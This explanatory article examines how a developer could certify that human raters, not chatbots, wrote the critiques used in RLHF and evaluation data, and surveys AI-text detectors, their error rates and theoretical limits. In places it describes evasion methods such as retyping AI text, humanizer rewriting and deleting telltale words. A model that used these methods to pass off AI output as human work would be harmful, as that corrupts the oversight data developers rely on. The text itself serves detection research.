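# Certifying Human Authorship and What It Means for Human Feedback and Oversight Data

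## What a certificate of human authorship would have to show

Companies that develop AI chatbots pay thousands of people to judge what the models write. In a common task, a rater reads a user's question and the chatbot's answer, scores the answer, and writes a short critique, noting, for example, that the answer flatters the user or gets a date wrong. The developer pays for the critique because it should reflect a person's judgment, but it arrives as a paragraph in a web form, and a chatbot can write a passable one in seconds. A certificate of human authorship would be proof, attached to the paragraph, that a person composed it.

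For now, buyers rely mostly on rules. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI's projects of this kind can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work. These reviewers may not use AI for any part of the job, including translating text or correcting grammar with Grammarly. They also may not run AI detectors, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. They look for repeated words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. Contractors have lost their jobs for using AI.

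The buyer wants to know that a person wrote the critique. That can mean at least five things:

- a person composed the content;
- a particular person composed it;
- a person typed it;
- a real person holds the account that submitted it;
- a person endorses it.

### How the five claims come apart

The buyer in the example cares about composition, and wants a person to have read the chatbot's answer, noticed what was wrong with it and worked out how to explain the fault. Human authorship, in the strict sense, means only that a person did this work.

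A buyer may also need to know that a particular person composed the text. Someone who hires a nurse to judge medical answers, for example, wants the nurse's own critique. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) uses "human authorship" only for the claim that some human composed a text, and "authenticity" for the claim that a specific individual did. Condrey separates the two deliberately, because his scheme would prove human authorship from a writer's keystrokes while hiding who the writer is. It hides the writer's identity because typing patterns can reveal an illness or a state of mind.

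Proof that a person typed a text does not show that they composed it. A rater can open a chatbot's critique on one screen and type it out by hand on another. Condrey calls this a retype attack, and notes that simple checks on keystroke timing typically miss it because a person is in fact typing. Copying may still leave traces. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the gaps between keystrokes track the complexity of the content when people compose, and do so much less when they transcribe. Keystrokes can therefore be evidence of composition, but only by inference from their rhythm.

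Verifying that an account belongs to a real person is even weaker evidence that a person wrote the text posted from it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once. Holders can prove to a website that they are real people without revealing anything else. This would make it hard for one fraudster to pose as two hundred raters, but it would not stop a rater with a valid credential from pasting in a chatbot's critique. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which fake accounts run by AI repost text that real people wrote.

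People sometimes answer doubts about who wrote a text by saying that its named author agrees with it. In August 2026 the detector Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and points out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process. His defence may be good enough for an op-ed, since readers mostly want to know what Druckenmiller is willing to stand behind. It is not enough for a rater's critique, because a rater can skim an AI critique and sincerely agree with it without exercising the judgment the developer paid for.

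Long before chatbots, the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the "speaker" into similar roles. *Footing* (Gill, 2023) explains that he distinguished the animator, who utters the words, from the author, who selected them, and the principal, whose beliefs they express. *Interactive Footing* (Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of a woman who retells how her husband asked their hosts whether they had picked their wallpaper or had been forced to accept it. She utters the words, but her husband chose them and is to blame for them. Typing, composing and endorsing correspond roughly to Goffman's roles. But his principal does not separate having an idea from adopting it, and someone who signs an AI model's draft may endorse ideas he didn't have until he read them.

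None of the five claims would show that the person worked carefully. One contractor told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Those labels were human in every sense above, so they would have qualified for a certificate.

### Mixed authorship

Whether a person composed a text often has no yes-or-no answer, because the text's content (what it asserts, and in what order) and its wording can have different sources.

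| How the text came about | Source of the content | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes, AI corrects the grammar | Person | Mostly the person |
| A person writes, AI translates | Person | AI |
| A person writes a detailed outline, AI writes the text | Mostly the person | AI |
| AI writes an outline, a person writes the text | Mostly AI | Person |
| AI writes a draft, a person polishes it | Mostly AI | Both |
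| AI writes, a person copies it out by hand | AI | AI |

If human authorship means composing the content, the top half of the table largely qualifies and the bottom half largely does not. The rule for OpenAI's reviewers is stricter and excludes every row. A reviewer who writes a comment in Portuguese and runs it through an AI translator has composed the comment but broken the rule. Presumably the rule is so blunt because nobody could enforce a finer one. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for recording how people write, points out that a detector given only the finished text cannot recover the human original behind an AI translation or show that an AI draft came before a person's edits.

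Detectors can give very different results for the same text depending on whether they assess its ideas or its wording. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) proposed describing the two separately, for instance with a brief outline of a text's main ideas and a list of its typical expressions. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, that assesses only the ideas. They reduced a million web documents to outlines, paraphrased these to remove the original wording, and trained the detector on the paraphrased outlines. When AI models wrote texts from full human outlines, Pangram, which assesses wording, flagged 92% of them as AI, while IdeaLens flagged 7%.

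Testing the reverse case required stories that people had certainly written themselves. Seventeen computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories in person from AI-generated outlines. The study avoided online crowd workers to reduce the chance that somebody would use AI. Pangram flagged 8% of these stories and IdeaLens flagged 68%.

The stories are the worrying case for a buyer of critiques. A rater who asks a chatbot what is wrong with an answer and rewrites the reply in his own words is submitting an AI judgment in human prose. A detector based on wording will mostly miss this. It can also penalise a rater whose judgment is entirely his own. Pangram flagged 55% of human essays after a language model had made only minor corrections, while IdeaLens flagged 0.5%. IdeaLens still can't serve as a certificate, because its 68% result comes from only fifty stories (95% interval 54% to 79%),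 it gives a single verdict even when the ideas came from both a human and an AI, and it is weaker on short texts, and most critiques are short.

One might give up on yes or no and certify a percentage. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested a score of this kind, which Xie and colleagues had published earlier the same year. The score credits a person with the share of a text that the person's prompt makes predictable. Let I(y) be a language model's total surprise at the text y when it sees the text alone, and I(y | x) its surprise when it also sees the prompt x. The score is

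1 − I(y | x) / I(y),

so a prompt that cuts the surprise from 100 units to 40 earns 0.6. Amin and colleagues took prompts that supplied only an article's title, added eight random identifiers such as PX-7A9-A11, and asked the model to work them into the article. Nobody could guess such a string without the prompt, and with the prompt it is almost certain, so it earns nearly full credit while adding nothing to the article. For one model, the same articles averaged 0.85 when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 0.15 when it saw the prompt without the identifiers.

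Even a repaired score could not show whether the person wrote the prompt. Suppose the record holds only a prompt and a finished text. A person who wrote the prompt contributed some amount c, while one who pasted it from another chatbot contributed nothing. The record is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the record must return the same number for both, and that number must be wrong by at least c/2 in one of them. This is a worst-case bound, and estimates can still be good on average where most people work in the same way. But a certificate concerns one text and one person, so the buyer needs evidence of how that text was produced.

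### What the developer does with the text

Which claim matters most depends on the use. People contribute writing and judgment at several points in making a chatbot. They write example answers, which the developer trains the model to imitate. They also compare outputs for reinforcement learning with human feedback, and Coyne (2026) describes the usual sequence in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters rank several of the model's outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. The developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data.) Later, people grade the finished model's answers in evaluations, and at each stage some people review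 the work of others.

Coyne finds three different views of what raters are for. The first is that they extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If so, an AI model that reproduced the designers' verdicts would do nearly as well, and it would hardly matter who composed a label. The other two are that raters supply evidence about facts or about what a community finds acceptable. On these views it matters a great deal whether a person composed the label, because a chatbot's label is not a person's independent observation. The rater's identity also matters if the buyer chose her for her expertise.

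Raters may also have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choices give the developer reasons to act. It then matters less whether they came up with their labels themselves. A voter who follows a newspaper's advice has still voted, so it might be enough that each label comes from a distinct real person who endorses it. The written critique in the opening example is valuable mostly as evidence, so proof of a real account or a sincere signature would not satisfy its buyer.

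### Two kinds of error

Any test for composition will make mistakes, and different mistakes harm different people. A detector is a program that estimates from the finished text whether an AI model wrote it. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as human. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. Researchers who work on certificates name the errors by whether a text is accepted as human. Condrey uses "false acceptance" for accepting a machine's text and "false rejection" for rejecting a person's.

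Zhu and colleagues make the false positive rate the main constraint on the detector in their platform, because a wrong flag casts suspicion on a writer who kept to the rules. That is the right priority for accusers, such as a teacher or a contractor's employer, who act on the texts that the detector flags. But the platform also puts the detector's result into a writing certificate, and false negatives harm the certificate's readers because they rely on the texts that pass.

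Developers of detectors often report a single figure, the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can hide how many AI texts a detector misses at the threshold a certifier would use. A detector that scores half of all AI texts above every human text and cannot tell the other half from human writing has an AUC of 0.75. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, it misses about 50% of AI texts. A detector whose scores for human and AI texts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUC of 0.75, but at the same false positive rate it then misses about 95%.

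Suppose a certificate relies on a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 10,000 critiques arrive, 1,000 of them AI-written. The detector wrongly flags 45 of the 9,000 human critiques and passes the other 8,955. Its miss rate determines how many of the 1,000 AI-written critiques also pass.

| Miss rate | AI texts passed | All texts passed | AI share of passed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 9,005 | 0.6% |
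| 50% | 500 | 9,455 | 5.3% |
| 96% | 960 | 9,915 | 9.7% |

With no detector at all the share would be 10%. At a miss rate of 96%, which is within reach of writers who set out to evade detection, the certificate improves on that by about a third of a percentage point. In general, if p is the share of AI texts among the submissions, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the AI share among passed texts is

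pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The false positive rate hardly affects the AI share among passed texts. If the miss rate stays at 5%, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 10% moves that share only from 0.56% to 0.61%, though the buyer then refuses 900 critiques by honest raters. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.5% and sell a certificate that adds almost nothing because the detector misses 96% of AI critiques. A flag from that detector is also weak evidence of AI authorship, since people wrote 45 of the 85 critiques it flags.

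## Detectors that judge the finished text

A detector is useful for certificates only if it catches most AI texts while keeping false positives tolerably rare. None came close in 2023, when a widely cited paper found 14 tools "neither accurate nor reliable", according to the news outlet Indicator. The best detectors are now far better on ordinary prose, but critiques of chatbot answers often don't fit that description.

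Most detectors work in one of two ways. Likelihood methods measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and AI writing from labelled examples.

### Measuring predictability

A language model reads a text from left to right and, at each step, gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The surprise of the token that comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the average surprise over the text is its log-perplexity. Chatbots tend to pick tokens that language models rate as likely more often than people do, so their texts tend to have lower log-perplexity. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies through the text. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

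The simplest detector of this kind flags every text whose log-perplexity is below some threshold. It can miss AI texts on unusual subjects. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a beekeeper on Mars, the detector sees the story but not the request, so the hives and airlocks surprise it and the story looks human. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for this with a second language model. Its score is

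B = L / X, where

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

X = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w p₁(w) log p₂(w).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the words of the text, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign at position i given the preceding words. L is the log-perplexity under the first model. X is the (log) cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the first model's predictions are under the second. The inner sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, so X reflects how unpredictable each position was, regardless of which word the writer chose there. In the Mars story, L and X are both high, so their ratio stays low. A low score suggests AI, because the writer kept choosing more predictable words than the context required.

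Binoculars can still mistake formulaic human prose for AI. If both models give "equal" a 90% probability after "all men are created" and give ten other words 1% each, the surprise of "equal" is 0.105 and the cross-perplexity term is 0.555. A text made up entirely of such positions would score 0.19, the ratio of the two. Where both models spread their probability evenly over ten words and the writer uses one of them, the ratio is 1. Text that consistently uses the expected words scores low whoever wrote it. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, name the Declaration of Independence as a human document on which perplexity methods fail, because language models have seen it in training. Plain prose and templates cause a milder form of the same problem, so an opening such as "Response A is better because" gives a likelihood method little evidence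 of who wrote the critique.

### Learning from matched pairs

Emi and Spero work at Pangram Labs, whose detector is a trained classifier that does not compute perplexity. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, to keep AI text out of the human examples. For some of these, they had a chatbot write a counterpart, called a mirror. Typically, the chatbot wrote a title for a human essay, then a new essay to fit that title. Because the two essays share a topic, the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by how they are written.

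Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping, because the classifier already got nearly all of them right. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They had a chatbot write mirrors of those documents, then trained the classifier again on the documents and their mirrors. This procedure, hard negative mining, reduces false positives by concentrating training on the human prose that looks most like AI prose.

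The classifier may still do worse on kinds of text it hasn't trained on. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of the training data, Pangram flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron as AI-written. After they added Enron emails to the training data, it flagged none of 1,000 others. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of text. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives rates for texts ranging from recipes to congressional transcripts, but not for critiques of chatbot answers.

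New AI models also cause detectors to miss AI-written text. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, notes that classifiers trained directly on raw text tend to be slightly more accurate than those that use measured features such as perplexity, but can get much worse when the prompt, the genre or the AI model changes. Vendors respond by retraining their detectors. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, reports that Pangram 3.3.2 missed 5.1% of texts from Google's Gemini models and that Pangram 4 misses 0.5%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of human authorship unless it comes with the detector's version and date.

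*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the detector a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. Both figures are the vendor's. According to Kharisma, the false positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text and the miss rate from about 520,000 texts by 26 AI models. The detector reads a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and then combines the labels into a verdict on each stretch of the document.

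Much of what raters write falls outside the scope that Pangram describes for its model. The model will not score texts under 50 words, and Pangram warns about short conversational replies, templated writing and text dominated by mathematical notation. *SnapJudge* (2026) supports the warning about mathematics. It gave Pangram 4 the text of proofs written by frontier AI models, extracted from PDF files, and the detector identified only 32% of them as AI-written. A buyer who pays mathematicians to criticise a chatbot's proofs would therefore learn very little when the detector labels their work human-written.

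### Accuracy on unaltered text

The best-known independent comparison is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Their corpus of 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and they matched the human passages with texts by four AI models of the time. Kharisma dates the human passages to before 2020 and gives false positive rates of 0.1% for Pangram, 0.2% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero.

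Jabarian and Imas then capped the false positive rate at the highest level a user would accept, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap, and measured how much AI text it still caught. Any detector can meet a cap by flagging almost nothing, but with the cap at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. This method slightly overstates every detector's performance because it sets the threshold on the same sample it uses for the score, while a real buyer has to choose the threshold beforehand.

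Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words, but they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts this short. Pangram 4 no longer accepts such texts, so buyers of critiques under 50 words cannot use it to check them.

A smaller test by Epoch AI had similar results. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each, published before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI also had three AI models write 297 passages from simple prompts. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

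A detector that flags no human texts in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags among n human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once f exceeds roughly 3/n. Epoch AI's 495 passages can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran the newer Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human documents with no flags, which lowers the bound to 0.03%. (One coauthor works at Pangram.) Kharisma calculates that confirming the advertised 0.0041% would take about 73,000 human texts. At a rate of 0.03%, 9,000 honest critiques would produce about three wrong flags, so the gap between 0.03% and 0.0041% matters less than whether any of these rates carries over to critiques.

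PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, tests detectors on data that their developers do not control. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which tested 24 detectors. The texts were human-written essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction, along with counterparts written by 14 AI models. Some of the AI texts were deliberately disguised. The best detector averaged 0.99 across several accuracy measures, compared with 0.92 for the best baseline.

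A detector can score this high and still flag many human texts as machine-written. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies has an AUC of 0.996 on the validation data, while Binoculars, which had no training on that data, has 0.918. PAN also prints a sample of its evaluation output with scores identical to the simple classifier's. In that sample, the detector flags 66 of 1,277 human texts, or 5.2%, which is ten times Jabarian and Imas's cap. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) starts from a further problem, which is that such classifiers do worse on texts unlike their training data.

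The 2025 round also included 22 human texts from a companion competition. The detectors flagged these 15% of the time on average, and two texts accounted for all the flags. One was an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty, which is highly formulaic. The other was a 2025 introduction to large language models, the only text in the set dated after ChatGPT's release. The results don't show whether its date, subject or phrasing caused the flags.

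### Abstracts from before and after ChatGPT

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the favourable results. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Pangram 3.2 flagged 14.9% of the unaltered recent abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. If those were false positive rates, Pangram's would be about thirty times the cap it met in Jabarian and Imas's test.

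The flags on recent abstracts may not be errors, because nobody knows how those abstracts were written. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some of the writers probably used it or something like it. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figures "flag rates". The abstracts from 2013 to 2015 serve as a control, and neither detector flagged any of them.

| Test | Texts | Date of the texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
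|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | Before 2020 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | Before 2022 | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues, older abstracts | 306 | 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues, recent abstracts | 336 | 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |

The share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged varied widely by field, from 2.1% in chemistry and 9.6% in computer science to 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. The long words common in the humanities don't seem to explain the difference, because theologians also used them in 2014, and Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues did, however, find higher scores in texts with more long and academic words.

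The two remaining explanations are that many of the recent authors had help from AI, or that detectors have become worse at recognising human prose as it has changed. The second is possible because the human documents behind Pangram's 2024 report all date from 2021 or earlier, so an abstract from 2014 resembles the detector's training data and could even be part of it. Academics may also have picked up phrases from the chatbots they read every day.

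Agreement between detectors is some evidence for the first explanation. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the first group and 490 of the second. Two detectors that work differently are unlikely to agree this often by chance, though they could share some mistakes.

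Separating the explanations properly requires recent prose that people certainly wrote. The stories that Rajendhran and colleagues collected in person come close, and Pangram flagged 8% of them. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 still misclassified 4% of stories from the same dataset. Neither figure is precise, because there were only about 50 stories, and some AI phrasing may have carried over from the AI outlines the writers used. Most of the flags on recent abstracts probably reflect AI help, but a false positive rate of a few percent on recent human prose remains possible. A buyer's critiques are all recent, so old texts cannot establish a detector's false positive rate on them, but the buyer could measure it by having some raters write critiques under supervision.

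### Lightly edited text

Karr and colleagues also had a Gemini model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk to honest writers who use permitted help. But their prompt asked for some changes and did not limit them to grammar. Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what help the rules allow. OpenAI bans its reviewers from using any AI help, and under that rule the flags would be correct and the detectors' errors would be the rewritten abstracts they missed.

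A single yes-or-no label handles such texts badly, so detectors have begun to grade them. Since December 2025 Pangram has sorted text into four grades, from fully human to fully AI-generated, with light and moderate assistance between them, as Pangram (2025) announced. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, put the boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kharisma reports that Pangram 4 calculates its score as

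P(AI-generated) + ½ P(AI-assisted).

A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the detector confidently classifies the text as AI-edited or that it assigns equal probability to a human author and an AI one. A buyer would treat those two cases very differently. *MixDetect* (2026) points out a related ambiguity, that texts with the same total amount of AI editing can differ in how much of the text the AI changed and how heavily it changed those parts. Its detector estimates the two separately, word by word.

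Researchers also disagree about how much AI editing a detector should flag. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after the edits pass a threshold, which it sets by comparing word sequences. Some public benchmarks count any text that has passed through a language model, even though the lightest edits in one of them change a median of 2% of the words. A detector designed to ignore light edits can therefore score poorly on these benchmarks even when it works as intended.

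Sorting mixed texts is still much harder than telling fully human texts from fully AI ones. In the second task of PAN's 2025 competition, systems sorted texts into six categories, such as human text that an AI model had polished and AI text that a person had edited. The best of 21 systems had an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of a category that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right, and 1 is perfect.) *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.82 for fully human and 0.85 for fully AI texts in one set of scientific writing, but about 0.6 for the two categories between them.

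*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing leaves a less regular trace than AI writing does. Some words can still reveal AI editing, though anyone who knows which ones can delete them. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

When tools such as Grammarly have edited human student writing, Pangram 4 labels 0.01% of it as fully AI-generated, compared with 0.18% for its predecessor, according to vendor figures that Kharisma reports. Pangram 4 is therefore more likely to label an honest rater's polished critique "AI-assisted" than "AI-generated", but the buyer still has to decide how to treat that rater.

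### Non-native writers

Many raters write in a second language, and early detectors were biased against such writers. Emi and Spero describe a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested commercial detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners, and found this bias consistently. The likely cause is that learners use simpler language, which makes their prose more predictable. GPTZero later updated its model, but Emi and Spero still put its false positive rate on these essays at 7.7%, or 1.1% if texts labeled "Possible AI Content" don't count as flagged.

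Trained classifiers seem to have largely solved this problem. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school-age learners, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. These results again come from Pangram's own tests. The TOEFL essays are also public, and Masrour and colleagues warn that developers can easily train on public benchmarks. Pangram reports that its competitor Turnitin falsely flagged 1.4% of longer essays by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers. Those rates are far higher than Pangram's own, but they show almost no bias against non-native writers.

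The remaining disadvantage comes from translation and editing tools, which non-native writers have more reason to use. Pangram 3.3 flagged 0.17% of human academic texts that had been through Google Translate (one of 600), compared with 0.02% of English originals. Rewriting with a chatbot is riskier, judging by how Gemini's edits affected the abstracts. Karr and colleagues warn that this will hurt multilingual writers, though they did not test any. Raters who write in other languages may instead benefit when the detector misses AI text. Kharisma reports a 5.3% miss rate for Pangram 4 in Urdu.

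### Human and AI readers

People who know chatbots well can be very good detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors*, hired readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can do this but point out that it does not scale. A buyer would have to pay five skilled readers to check each critique, which could easily cost more than the critique.

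Desai and colleagues show that chatbots, once poor at judging whether AI wrote a text, can now do it well. Hao still calls the method highly unreliable, but that is out of date. The study gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same prompt and one document at a time. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o had 55% accuracy at judging who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 94%. On the full collection of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

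These models also give reasons for their verdicts, which an accused rater can answer, but the reasons are not always sound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must be human because a date in it placed it before chatbots. On texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

Detectors have advanced most in judging whether a text's ideas came from AI, which matters for catching reworded chatbot critiques. IdeaLens caught 68% of the human-written stories with AI ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 caught 98% and flagged none of the sample's fully human documents as having AI ideas. Other frontier models varied widely, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 30%. However, Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, and a three-sentence critique contains far fewer ideas to judge.

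## Why evasion works and what theory says about the limit

Detectors have done well mostly on texts that nobody had tried to disguise. A rater who wants to pass off a chatbot's critique as his own can have another program rewrite it first, and a detector may then miss nearly all such critiques. The rewritten text may still differ from human writing in some way that the detector hasn't learned, or there may be no difference left to learn. Retraining helps only in the first case. The best-known theorem on detection is about the second case, while the experiments on evasion mostly seem to show the first.

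### The overlap between human and AI text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that holds for every detector, including those nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains this distance with two lotteries. One draws a text at random from what people write and the other from what an AI model writes. If a text x has probability P_H(x) in the human lottery and P_A(x) in the AI lottery, then

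TV = 1 − Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts and measures how much the lotteries overlap. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. It is also a ceiling on what any detector can achieve, because a detector with a false positive rate of f can catch at most a share f + TV of the AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem follows from this ceiling:

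AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that a share TV of the AI texts could never come from a person, that the same share of the human texts could never come from an AI model, and that every other text has the same probability under both distributions. Given one AI text and one human text, the best possible detector can tell which is which unless both belong to the overlap, which happens with probability (1 − TV)². Then it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time. Its AUC is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the bound. Any other kind of overlap with the same TV gives an AUC that is no higher.

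If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, a detector's best possible AUC is 0.875, and if TV is 0.2, it is 0.68. If a certifier insists on a false positive rate of 0.5%, no detector can catch more than 50.5% of AI texts in the first case or 20.5% in the second. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

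The theorem doesn't give the total variation distance for any actual model, so it can't show that current models are near the limit. In the 2023 version of *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues wrote that detection would not necessarily become as bad as guessing, though they used the phrase "impossibility result" in their abstract. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they replaced that phrase with "fundamental challenges".

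Detectors' test results can give a lower bound on TV, because no detector's catch rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than TV. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI texts in Desai and colleagues' test with almost no false positives. TV for those texts must therefore be about 0.97 or more, so chatbots that write in their usual way are still far from the limit. Poor results don't give an upper bound. If a detector catches only 2% of humanized texts, the texts may be indistinguishable from human ones, or the detector may be weak.

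One objection to the theorem is that AI models choose words with pseudorandom numbers. Strictly speaking, a model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and TV is always close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a feasible amount of computing time, so the bound changes negligibly for real detectors.

A more practical difficulty is that there is no single TV to measure. Schnell notes that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft do not write from the same distribution, and that an AI model's output changes with its version, its prompt and any later editing. The theorem applies to any pair of distributions, even one person's writing and a model's imitation of it. For a buyer of critiques, the relevant pair is what the raters write and what a chatbot writes when asked for a critique. TV for this pair may be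 low because the texts are short, and adding sentences to a text can't lower TV and usually raises it. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on paraphrased text, using single sentences and pairs of sentences. Binoculars' AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 across the five tasks, roughly what guessing would give.

### Many texts from one rater

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has many texts from the same source. If those texts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the total variation distance (TV) between n human texts and n AI texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the single-text TV is above zero. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the single-text value, so halving it quadruples the number needed. Schnell sees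 no contradiction between the two results, because Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens as the human and AI distributions move together, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much one can learn from the remaining gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea, and the AUC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. Combining two independent scores that follow bell curves would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so part of the gain probably has another cause.

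The principle could still help a buyer a great deal, because a rater may submit hundreds of critiques. Suppose a weak detector flags 10% of AI critiques and 1% of human ones. A clean result on a single critique would be almost no evidence that a human wrote it. But over 300 critiques, an honest rater collects about 3 flags and a rater who always uses a chatbot collects about 30. If the flags are independent and the buyer investigates everyone with 12 or more, the buyer will wrongly investigate fewer than one in 10,000 honest raters and miss fewer than one in 10,000 constant chatbot users.

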